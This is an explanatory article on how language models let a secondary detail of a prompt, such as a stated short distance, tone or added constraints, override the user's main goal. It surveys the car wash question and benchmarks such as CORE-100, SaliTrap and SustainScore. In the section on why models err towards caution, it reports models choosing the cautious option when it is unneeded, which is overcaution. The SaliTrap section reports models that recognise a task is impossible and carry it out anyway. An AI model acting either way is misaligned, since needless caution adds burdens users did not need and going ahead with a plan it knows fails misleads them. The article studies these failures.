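# When language models treat a secondary detail of an instruction as the main goal

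## What misprioritisation is, and how a model weighs the words of a prompt

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take their instructions as ordinary text, called a prompt. A prompt usually contains a task and some remarks about how to do it, and a model can follow the remarks but neglect the task. Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chat assistant and asks for a summary in a friendly tone. The reply is friendly, but it congratulates the tenant on the new flat and mentions the garden while leaving out the rent and the notice period, which a useful summary of a lease would include.

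*Semantic misprioritisation* is a descriptive label for a failure in which a model's answer follows a secondary detail of a request at the expense of its primary goal. The *primary goal* is what the user wants done, and an answer that doesn't achieve it is of no use to them. A *secondary detail* is a clause or fact that qualifies the primary goal, such as a tone, length, format or distance.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides a prompt into a core task and a set of constraints on how to perform it. It covers five types of constraint: length, keyword, method, style and structure. All five are secondary details in most requests. A secondary detail can also be a fact rather than an instruction, as when a model advises someone to walk to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away.

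### Telling the goal from the detail

Removing one part of the request and checking whether the rest is still worth answering helps to separate the main goal from a secondary detail. The tenant still wants the summary and can use it without "in a friendly tone", but the tone instruction has nothing to apply to if the summary is removed.

The test is harder to apply when a detail that looks secondary is part of the main goal. Suppose a landlord must by law attach a summary of at most 200 words to the lease, and a longer one is void. Grammatically, the word limit resembles the friendly tone, since both modify "summarise" and the request makes sense without either. But the test depends on how useful the answer is to the person who asked, and the landlord cannot use a 300-word summary, however well written. The limit therefore belongs to the main goal, together with the rent and the notice period.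 A model fails the landlord if it drops the notice period to get under 200 words, or if it keeps everything and runs to 300. If the terms do not fit, the useful answer is to tell the landlord.

The test therefore depends on facts outside the prompt. The same phrase can be a detail in one office and part of the goal in another, and a model given only the prompt may be unable to tell which.

A bad answer counts as misprioritisation only if the detail caused it. A model that leaves out the rent even when nobody mentions tone is simply bad at summarising leases. Running the request with and without the detail tests this. Qi and colleagues make this comparison by keeping only the tasks that a model solves without constraints, then adding constraints that its successful answer already met. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead edit one fact so that an unstated requirement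 no longer applies, and check whether the model's choice changes. A model that always picks the cautious option gets the original question right and the edited one wrong.

Scoring must follow the same order of importance. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) gives an example from ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 prompts that combine tasks with constraints. If a prompt asks for a news story on a given topic in a given format, a story on another topic fails even when the format is correct. A scorer that checked only the format would give that story full marks.

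### Four failures that look similar

A model *omits an instruction* when it drops a request without favouring another part of the prompt. For example, a lease summary that states every term but uses stiff legal prose omits the instruction about tone. Omission becomes more common as a conversation goes on. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, followed 89 per cent of the constraints in force at the first turn of a conversation and 65 per cent at the eighth. Omission also depends on where an instruction appears. In an experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), compliance with identical instructions ranged from 26 per cent when they appeared in a software tool's description to 65 per cent when the prompt repeated them. However, an instruction's content explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did.

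Some prompts contain incompatible instructions from two parties. The developer of an assistant writes a system message, a standing set of instructions that normally outranks what the user types. In one example from *IHEval* (2025), the main instruction is to extract the verbs from the user's message, and a conflicting instruction is to translate the passage into Spanish. No answer can satisfy both, and the model errs if it obeys the wrong one. In a related test of formatting rules, scores fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more parts of the conversation contradicted the system message. The tenant's request contains no such conflict, because a summary can be friendly and also state the rent.

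With an *ambiguous request*, the problem begins with the prompt. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, give the example "Make it better", which leaves the model to guess which aspect to improve. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, writes that the model tends to pick one reading without asking, and that engineers then mistake the result for bad reasoning. A clearer prompt fixes this failure, but it would help the tenant less, because the tenant's request already has one obvious reading.

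A model can also be *misled by irrelevant text*, such as the rest of a log file when the user wants a summary of one event in it. This is hard to separate from misprioritisation. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) counts distances among the "salient but task-irrelevant details" that draw a model into calculation. But it is odd to call a distance irrelevant in a question about walking or driving, since it would settle the question for most other errands. It seems more useful to ask whether the user had a reason to include the text. An advertisement that slipped into the lease file is noise, while a distance that the user states in order to get advice qualifies the request, even when it should not decide the answer.

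Neither of the two taxonomies describes misprioritisation directly. Vinay's list of fifteen failures has an entry for missed task constraints, but its example is the reverse case, where the reasoning is correct but the format is wrong. The nearest entry in Tian and colleagues' list is the overloaded prompt, such as a request to translate some code, speed it up and summarise it all at once. The model may do one of these tasks and neglect the others, but each is a goal in its own right.

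### The names under which the research appears

The evidence therefore has to come from work that uses other terms. Li and colleagues describe *heuristic override*, in which a model follows a conspicuous cue, such as a short distance, over a requirement the user left unstated. Wu and colleagues call much the same thing *salience bias*. Qi and colleagues use *interference* for cases where constraints the user does state make the model worse at the task. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) concerns *dilution*, where an instruction that works on its own loses its effect inside a longer prompt.

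Two further terms come from attempts to make models follow instructions more closely. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, warn of *oversteering*, in which engineers intervene inside a model to strengthen an instruction but emphasise it so much that task accuracy and text quality both fall. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, call a closely related problem *instruction over-focus*. Both problems result from an engineer's intervention, whereas heuristic override and interference arise from the prompt alone. A failure that an engineer can produce by amplifying a clause need not have the same cause as one that arises without intervention, which limits what evidence about one can show about the other.

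### How attention turns scores into weights

Several of these researchers look for a cause or a remedy in attention, the calculation that sets how much each part of the prompt counts while the model writes. A model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, distinguish two main kinds of computation in the stack. Some layers process information at one position in the text, and attention layers move information between positions. The word "rent" can therefore affect a sentence that the model writes 2,000 tokens later only through attention.

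The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. An attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the key of each token in the text so far, and a closer match gives a higher score. The value is the information that the token passes on. For a current token $i$ and another token $j$,

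$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij})}{\sum_{n} \exp(S_{in})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

$S_{ij}$ is the score, $A_{ij}$ is the *attention weight*, and $o_i$ is the layer's output for token $i$. $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products, and very large scores make a model hard to train, so the formula divides the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the scores in range.

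The middle expression is the *softmax*. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights in each row add up to 1. A mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights 0, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

A layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, each time with its own learned versions of the queries, keys and values. Each parallel calculation is an *attention head*. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, with 64 entries in each query and key, and argued that a single head would average away distinctions that several heads can keep. Each head in each layer gives the word "rent" a separate weight for every token the model writes, so no single number measures how much attention the model pays to that word. Researchers have to average these weights or choose among them.

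A small example shows what the softmax does. Take one head with only two tokens to draw on, "rent" and "friendly", both with a score of 0. Since $e^0 = 1$, each gets a weight of $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. Now add 1.1 to the score of "friendly". Because $e^{1.1}$ is almost exactly 3, the weights become

$$A_{\text{friendly}} = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75, \qquad A_{\text{rent}} = \frac{1}{3+1} = 0.25 .$$

The score of "rent" is still 0, but its weight has halved because the weights must add up to 1, so whatever one token gains, the others lose. Only the difference between scores matters, so the result would be the same if both scores had started at 5, or if we had subtracted 1.1 from "rent" and left "friendly" alone. The formula doesn't mark tokens as part of the goal or part of a detail. If a model ranks the two correctly, it does so through scores and values it learned in training.

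Scores before the softmax are also known as logits, and the added 1.1 is a *logit bias*. Guardieiro and colleagues note that adding a constant $c$ to a score multiplies its term in the softmax by $e^c$. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives the reverse, that scaling a weight by a factor $m$ amounts to adding $\log m$ to the score. A method that multiplies weights and one that adds to scores can therefore have the same effect on the model.

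The *attention share* of a span, meaning a run of neighbouring tokens such as one clause, is the sum of the weights that fall on it. In the example, "friendly" on its own is a span with a share of 0.75. Venkateswaran and Contractor write the share as

$$\psi(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}} A_{ij},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of tokens in the span. If every token in the span receives the same logit bias $B$, the softmax gives a new share of

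$$\psi' = \frac{e^{B}\psi}{e^{B}\psi + 1 - \psi} .$$

With $\psi = 0.5$ and $B = 1.1$, this gives the 0.75 of the example. In a longer prompt, where "in a friendly tone" takes up four tokens out of 2,000 and all scores are equal, the phrase starts with a share of 0.002. A bias of 1.1 triples that to about 0.006, and the lease loses less than half a per cent of its weight. A bias of 7 raises the share to about 0.69, and every token of the lease keeps less than a third of its original weight. How much weight a given bias takes from the rest of the prompt therefore depends on the share the favoured span starts with.

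An attention weight shows where information can flow, not whether the model used it. The output adds up weighted values, so a large weight on a very small value contributes little, a point that *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made about earlier language models. Suppose the values of "friendly" and "rent" point in the same direction but have lengths of 0.2 and 3. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 they add 0.15 and 0.75 to the output, and "rent" supplies five sixths of it with a quarter of the weight. Direction matters too. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define a token's contribution as

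$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j),$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value after the layer's final projection. The cosine is negative when a token pushes against the rest of the output. To test the measure, they erased the tokens that it ranked as important and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text, then did the same with the tokens that raw attention weights ranked highest. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw attention weights were the poorest guide to which tokens mattered. The first token of a text often receives a great deal of attention and adds almost nothing. Attention patterns can also fail to separate good answers from bad ones: in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of prompts that forbid a word, the pattern that seemed to betray a failure occurred in 90 per cent of the failures and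 93 per cent of the successes.

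## The car wash question: a stated distance outweighs the errand

In February 2026, people began sharing a question that most chat assistants got wrong. The user writes, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asks whether to walk or drive. Assistants usually recommended walking because the distance was so short. But the user's main goal is to wash the car, so the car has to be at the car wash.

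*洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026) reported on 13 February that ChatGPT had told an X user to walk, partly because the car might get dirty on the way. A Taiwanese influencer then repeated the question and got the same advice from ChatGPT. Gemini told him to drive and asked whether he meant to wash the car by telekinesis. Two days later, a Mastodon user posted the version researchers usually cite, in which Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking.

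A larger test followed within the week. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question once, and 42 of the 53 answered "walk". He then asked each model ten times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied from run to run. A polling firm put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive. Opper, the company behind the test, sells access to many models through one interface, but it published the full record of the runs.

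Counting correct answers can credit a model that missed the purpose of the errand. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten repeat runs it made the same argument about food production but concluded each time that the user should walk. It never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, yet a scorer who looked only for the word "drive" would have marked its first answer correct.

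### How the distance and the errand add up

To see what an answer depends on, Li and colleagues began with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that researchers can read off the exact probability of each possible next word. They asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, added the word "Final:" where the reply would begin, and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

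$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.3 means "walk" is about ten times as likely as "drive", since $e^{2.3} \approx 10$. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. The researchers also tested errands to a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Across the three errands, the six models got 9 of 108 prompts right.

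They then moved the car wash, in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop. For coffee the sensible answer changes with the distance, while for the car wash it is always to drive. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would keep its car wash score below zero at every distance. In all seven models, however, the two curves had much the same shape, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97, and the car wash curve simply lay lower:

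$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta .$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from $-2.0$ to $-10.1$ across the models. Qwen3-32B's score for walking was 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance, so the errand made driving more likely, but the model still strongly preferred walking. As the distance increased, it first preferred driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop. The errand therefore affects the model's answer, but a short distance can outweigh it.

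The mistake is the part of the curve above zero, not the slope. Someone who knows that the car has to come along can still be surer about driving when the car wash is 100 kilometres away. It is also hard to say how much of $\delta$ reflects any grasp of this requirement, because the coffee question changes the place as well as the errand, and the word "car" alone may make "drive" more likely.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred driving in all six phrasings, though its car wash curve also fell with distance. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with, 0.9 for coffee at 10 metres, so a shift of about 2.5 was enough to make it favour driving everywhere. Its written answers were much less accurate. It was right in one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test and had the lowest overall score of 14 models in the larger test that Li and colleagues ran next. The scores after "Final:" measure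 which answer a model favours before it has written any reasoning, and its full reply can reach a different one.

The researchers also altered parts of the question to see which ones the answer depended on. Blanking out the distance, making it vaguer or replacing it with a long one moved every model towards driving. Altering the errand generally had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. When they changed the distance to 100 kilometres and the errand to buying a coffee, the distance mattered about 9 to 38 times as much as the errand in the six failing models. With the vaguer wording "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio fell to between 1.2 and 19, and in GPT-OSS-120B the errand mattered more. The exact ratios mean little, because "not far" still suggests walking and 100 kilometres is extreme. The researchers base their argument on the distance curves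 instead.

Adding considerations together can also produce the right answer. Li and colleagues ran similar tests in which the tempting option was a cheaper shop that didn't offer the service, or carrying a heavy purchase home. The curves with and without the obstacle again had similar shapes, but the obstacle shifted the score so far that most of the models chose correctly at every price or distance. In the car wash question, the errand shifts the score too little to outweigh the stated distance.

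### Testing whether the answer changes with the errand

The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) extends the test to 500 prompts and 14 models, including some available only through a company's servers. Each scenario sets a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against an unstated requirement. There are five kinds of requirement: an object must be at the destination, as at the car wash; the chosen means must be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa home on foot; a precondition must be met, such as having four sound tyres before driving; the place must offer the service; and the place must be open.

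The models averaged 84.2 per cent on the 142 basic scenarios in which the requirement applied. They averaged only 61.5 per cent on scenarios where an object had to be present, compared with 81.7 to 93.3 per cent on the other kinds. On these presence scenarios, Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4 per cent, GPT-5.4 60.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1. Li and colleagues also wrote versions of 19 scenarios with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 per cent as the cue weakened.

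HOB also has versions in which the requirement no longer applies, such as a trip to the car wash counter for a gift card. Models averaged 73.9 per cent accuracy on these versions, so some recommended the car when it wasn't needed. But these versions differ from the originals by about ten words on average, which may explain some of the errors.

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by a very small edit. One edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", which a person can carry. Five people judged each version of each scenario, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the better action. The raters chose the cautious option, meaning the one that meets the requirement, in 96.5 per cent of judgements when the requirement applied and 9.8 per cent when it did not. These figures slightly overstate how well people do,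 because the researchers used the same judgements to select the scenarios.

The score comes from the two versions together. Let $p_A$ be the share of answers that choose the cautious option when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ the share that choose it after the edit has removed the requirement. The *selectivity* of a model is

$$S = p_A - p_R .$$

Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the cautious option when the requirement applied, so $p_A = 1.00$. It also chose that option in 18 per cent of answers when the requirement did not apply, which gives a selectivity of $S = 1.00 - 0.18 = 0.82$. A model that recommended the car for every errand would get a perfect score on the usual kind of test, but its selectivity would be 0 because $p_A$ and $p_R$ would both be 1. The table shows the figures for four of the ten models and for the human raters.

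| | Cautious when required ($p_A$) | Cautious when not required ($p_R$) | Selectivity ($S$) | $p_A$ when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on $p_A$ and fourth on selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters. The last column shows how unevenly the misses are distributed. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the requirements about presence but met every requirement of the other four kinds. When a user asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the models recommended driving 46 per cent of the time on average.

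Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of models released since the summer of 2026. Li and colleagues collected their CORE-100 answers in July. In two undated polls by Opper, most models wrongly chose walking. The *AI Roundtable Poll* of 50 models recorded 36 of 49 votes for walking, and the *AI Roundtable Open Poll* of 35 models recorded 22 for walking and 12 for driving. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly recommended driving in another of Opper's polls, but that was only one answer.

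A correct answer to the original question is also less informative than it was in February. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the research scientist Marina Danilevsky argues that models have since learned the example from Reddit. If so, a new model can answer correctly without being any better at similar errands, so the tyre question is the more useful test.

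### Why models also err towards caution

All ten models in CORE-100 chose the cautious option when it was unnecessary more often than they missed a real requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 scenarios, and there was no scenario in which it usually followed the cue in both versions.

Li and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for a cause inside the models, but the pattern suggests that a model may have learned to treat the more careful option as the safe answer to this general type of question. Such a preference would persist when "couch" is replaced with "lamp", because the rest of the prompt stays the same. It would also explain why needless caution was about equally common for all five kinds of requirement, at 19 to 28 per cent, while the misses were concentrated in the presence requirement.

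One of their prompts induced the same error. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and then to check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek R1 was already good at meeting real requirements, and the prompt barely changed that, but its rate of needless caution rose by 31 percentage points. Imagining an obstacle apparently led the model to answer as though it were real.

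Scoring methods may encourage the habit. Researchers often use a second model to mark answers, and they may tell it which requirement a scenario tests. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 that information for both versions of a scenario, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited version as wrong. It made no such errors when it saw only the question, the correct answer and the reply. Training a model on such biased marks would reward caution even when it isn't needed, although there is no evidence that any developer has done so.

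Selectivity weights the two errors equally, but walking to the car wash is the worse error for the user. It leaves the car unwashed, so the primary goal fails, and only this error is misprioritisation. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol but still gets the card. The needless drives matter mainly as a check on the car wash result, because they show which correct answers came from a general preference for driving.

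### Salience bias when the task is impossible

Wu and colleagues used far more distracting details in their July 2026 paper on salience bias. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, each with about six numbers that could prompt a calculation. In one, a worker must carry 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres in an open funnel. The user gives the funnel's dimensions, the worker's pace and the price per trip, then asks how many trips the job will take and what it will cost. The correct reply is that the sand will pour out of the funnel. In other requests, the user wants to pay a supermarket with game tokens or raise the mark of an exam that is already over.

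The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the impossibility and declined the task in 54.8 per cent of cases. Eight models did so in fewer than 30 per cent, and the lowest, MiniMax-M2.7, did so in 8.8 per cent. The more numbers a request contained, the less often the models avoided the trap, and this held within each of the four types of request. Requests in which a tool lacked a necessary property, as in the funnel example, were the hardest on average.

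These rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had models rewrite the requests repeatedly and kept the versions that strong models failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models that tried the drafts, and both also took the final test. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote and judged many of the drafts, so its first place is hard to interpret.

In many of the failures, the model recognised the problem and answered anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0 per cent of all cases, pointing out early that the plan could not work and then calculating the trips and costs. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2 per cent of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure excludes the 27.1 per cent of all cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. With those included, GLM-5.1 went ahead in about 62 per cent of the answers that identified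 the problem at the start. That is still a high rate, though some users might be content with a warning followed by the calculation they asked for.

The researchers then tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took the cases in which four models had noticed the trap and still complied, and asked directly about the underlying fact, for instance whether an open funnel can carry sand. The models answered correctly in more than 90 per cent of these cases. The researchers conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge that the models have. But the models had already shown that knowledge by pointing out the trap, so a high success rate was likely. The experiment left out the requests that a model carried out without objection, where missing knowledge would be the most natural explanation.

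SaliTrap also contains no requests that can succeed, so a model that rejected everything would get a nearly perfect score. Telling models to check first whether the tools and conditions were adequate for the task raised GLM-5.1's success rate from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5 per cent. But we can't tell from these results how often the same instruction would make a model refuse a sensible request.

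### Prompts that make a model state the goal first

A simple fix would be to have the model write down what the user wants before it answers. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with STAR, a framework from job interview coaching. The model had to fill in the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo asked about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each condition.

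With no added instructions the model was never right, and telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. With STAR it recommended driving in 17 of the 20 trials. Jo also tried replacing the framework with facts about a user named Sarah, who was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway, and the model was right in 6 trials. With both STAR and these facts, it was right in 19 of 20.

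The task line seems to be the main influence on the answer. In all 17 successes the model had written a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three failures the task was about the person. A model produces each word based on everything before it, so writing that the car must get to the car wash makes "drive" a more likely answer. Jo didn't examine the model's internal workings, but the match between the task line and the answer supports this explanation.

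When the model was wrong, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking. The model almost always corrected itself after failures without STAR, but after only two of the three failures with it. Jo infers that a structured argument for the wrong answer is harder to abandon. Three failures are too few to show that, and the follow-up question largely reveals the answer.

Jo's second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the framework into the system prompt of a real product, an interview coaching tool. With the short STAR prompt alone, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials. With the same framework inside the product's prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

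The long prompt also included instructions to lead with specifics and keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. Jo thinks instructions like these made the model state a conclusion before going through the four steps. In a separate trial with the product, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", then reasoned correctly through the steps, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

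Jo suggests that the instructions in the long prompt compete for the model's attention, but did not measure attention weights. The two prompts also differ in more than length. The product's prompt gives the model the role of a candidate in a job interview, so the model's main task may have become sounding like a good candidate. Testing a 60-line prompt without that role, or without the advice to lead with specifics, would help separate these explanations. Both studies cover only a single question and a single family of models.

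The paired tests were less encouraging. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on each of four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, or break the goal into the steps and resources it needs. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a reliable gain, with DeepSeek R1's selectivity rising by just 0.04 when it broke down the goal. For GPT-5.4, listing the conditions barely changed the rate of missed requirements and increased needless caution by about five percentage points.

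These models had less room to improve than Jo's, which began at zero, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence scenarios in CORE-100, and none of the three instructions noticeably reduced those misses.

The format of the answer may matter more. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply, so unless a model reasons privately beforehand, it has to choose before it can list any conditions, much as Jo's long prompt led it to do. DeepSeek R1, the one model that clearly gained, does reason before it replies. HOB lets models answer freely. On that benchmark, the instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten samples from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent, with gains both when the requirement applied and when it did not. Li and colleagues caution that the two benchmarks differ in several ways, so answer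 order is only a plausible explanation. A version of CORE-100 that put the choice on the last line would test this explanation.

Even with free answers, the overall score can be misleading. With the same instruction, Llama 4 Scout's score on HOB rose from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent, but all of the gain came from scenarios in which the requirement no longer applied. Where it did apply, its score fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent, so if anything the instruction made the car wash type of error more common.

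More private reasoning might have the same effect as these prompts. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted by IBM, says that the models failing the question are typically small or have their "thinking" setting switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right in 8 of 10 runs with reasoning and in none without. But extra reasoning helps only if the model uses it to work out what the errand requires. Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and DeepSeek R1 scored 57.8 per cent on HOB's presence scenarios.

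### A wrong priority or a missing inference

One objection is that a model that gets this wrong has made a poor inference rather than misjudged priorities. The user never says that the car is at home or that it must be at the car wash, so the model has to work this out, and the prompt contains no second instruction for it to rank too low. Some people on social media went further and blamed the question for leaving out necessary information.

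The complaint that the question leaves out facts is weak. The blog post *The Car Wash Test* argues that ordinary conversation supplies them. Unless someone says otherwise, we assume that they have their car with them, that it runs, and that they want it washed at the place they named. Most people in Wunderlich's poll made these assumptions when given only two buttons and no explanation. An assistant could ask where the car is, but Hay says that this "would get annoying really quickly".

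The claim about inference is stronger, and CORE-100 offers good evidence for it. Li and colleagues added one clause to each scenario that stated the requirement without giving the answer, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Every model then answered correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. Llama 4 Scout rose from 80 to 97 per cent, and GPT-5.4 from 92 to 97. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, changed almost nothing. So the models usually put a requirement ahead of a tempting cue when the requirement is stated.

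The fact that Jo supplied helped much less. When told that the car was in the driveway, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 30 per cent of trials. The model still had to connect the car's current location with where it needed to be, so a missing inference would explain Jo's result as well as a wrong priority would.

Some replies do look like a wrong priority, because the model mentions the need to bring the car but doesn't act on it. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the wash, and then chose walking. Jo estimates that about a tenth of the failures mentioned that the car had to be there but still recommended walking. The GLM-5.1 answers that described an impossible plan and then calculated its cost also belong in this group.

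Most car wash failures seem to be of the other sort, in which the distance produces an answer before the requirement comes up. They still fit the definition of misprioritisation, which concerns what shapes the answer and how the answer affects the user. Changing the distance moved all seven open models towards driving, and a recommendation to walk leaves the car dirty. But the distinction matters for fixing the failure by adjusting attention. An engineer can give more weight to "wash my car" because those words are in the prompt. The prompt doesn't say that the car has to be there, so extra attention would help only if it led the model to infer this.

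## Adding constraints to a task the model can already solve

The car wash question leaves a requirement unstated, so a model may answer wrongly because it fails to infer it. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models tasks they had already solved, with constraints that their own answers had already met. In one task, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic, for a total of 122. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve this. The researchers then told it to avoid the word "metal", work out each person's number before adding them, write at least 18 sentences and use clear headings. The model wrote a long, well-organised answer and got the right number for each person, but it added 40, 36 and 46 to get 86. At the end, it checked the differences between the three numbers but not the total.

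### From a correct answer to a set of constraints

To build such a test, Qi and colleagues turn features of each correct answer into instructions. For length and keywords, a script counts the sentences or finds the words and fills in a template. For method, style and structure, another model writes a one-sentence instruction based on the answer. The researchers checked 200 of these constraints by hand, and 195 fitted the original answer. They call the constraints *self-evident* because the model had already met them without being instructed to. They then add five constraints to the task, one of each type, and run the model again.

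*SustainScore* is the share of solved tasks that the model still solves:

$$\text{SustainScore} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_{\text{succ}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{succ}}} J_x\big(M(x \oplus C_x)\big).$$

$\mathcal{X}_{\text{succ}}$ is the set of tasks that model $M$ solves without constraints, $C_x$ is the set of constraints taken from its answer to task $x$, and $x \oplus C_x$ is the prompt that combines the task and the constraints. $J_x$ is 1 if the model's answer to this prompt solves the task and 0 if not. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 sums without constraints, and 72 of those 80 with them. Its SustainScore is 72/80, or 90 per cent. The 20 sums it failed without constraints don't count.

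Qi and colleagues tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on maths, code and multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, keeping an average of 91.4 per cent of its correct answers (96.7 in maths, 92.6 in code and 85.0 on multi-hop questions). GLM-Z1-32B, an open model, kept 89.9 per cent in maths but only 38.2 in code.

Being good at the task and at following instructions did not guarantee a high score. GPT-4.1 mini solved 77.1 per cent of the programming tasks and scored 90.9 per cent on IFEval, a standard test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check. With the constraints added, it still lost about half of its correct programs.

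### How much of the loss comes from the constraints

SustainScore can only record losses, because it starts from questions the model answered correctly. Almost any change to a prompt will turn some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones, and SustainScore misses the second kind. This matters most when many of the model's right answers were lucky or uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 originally got only 45.1 per cent of the multi-hop questions right, so some of the right answers it lost may have been of this sort.

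To help gauge the size of this effect, Qi and colleagues ran a control experiment in which they reworded each maths problem to make it as long as the version with constraints, without adding any information. They also tried moving the constraints to the front, telling the model to prioritise a correct solution over the constraints, and telling it to think before writing an answer that met the constraints. The table gives the percentage of previously solved maths problems that each model still solved in these experiments.

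| | Longer wording, no constraints | Constraints after the task | Told to put the task first | Told to think first | Constraints before the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 86.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 90.6 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 77.9 | 87.9 |
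| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 91.4 |

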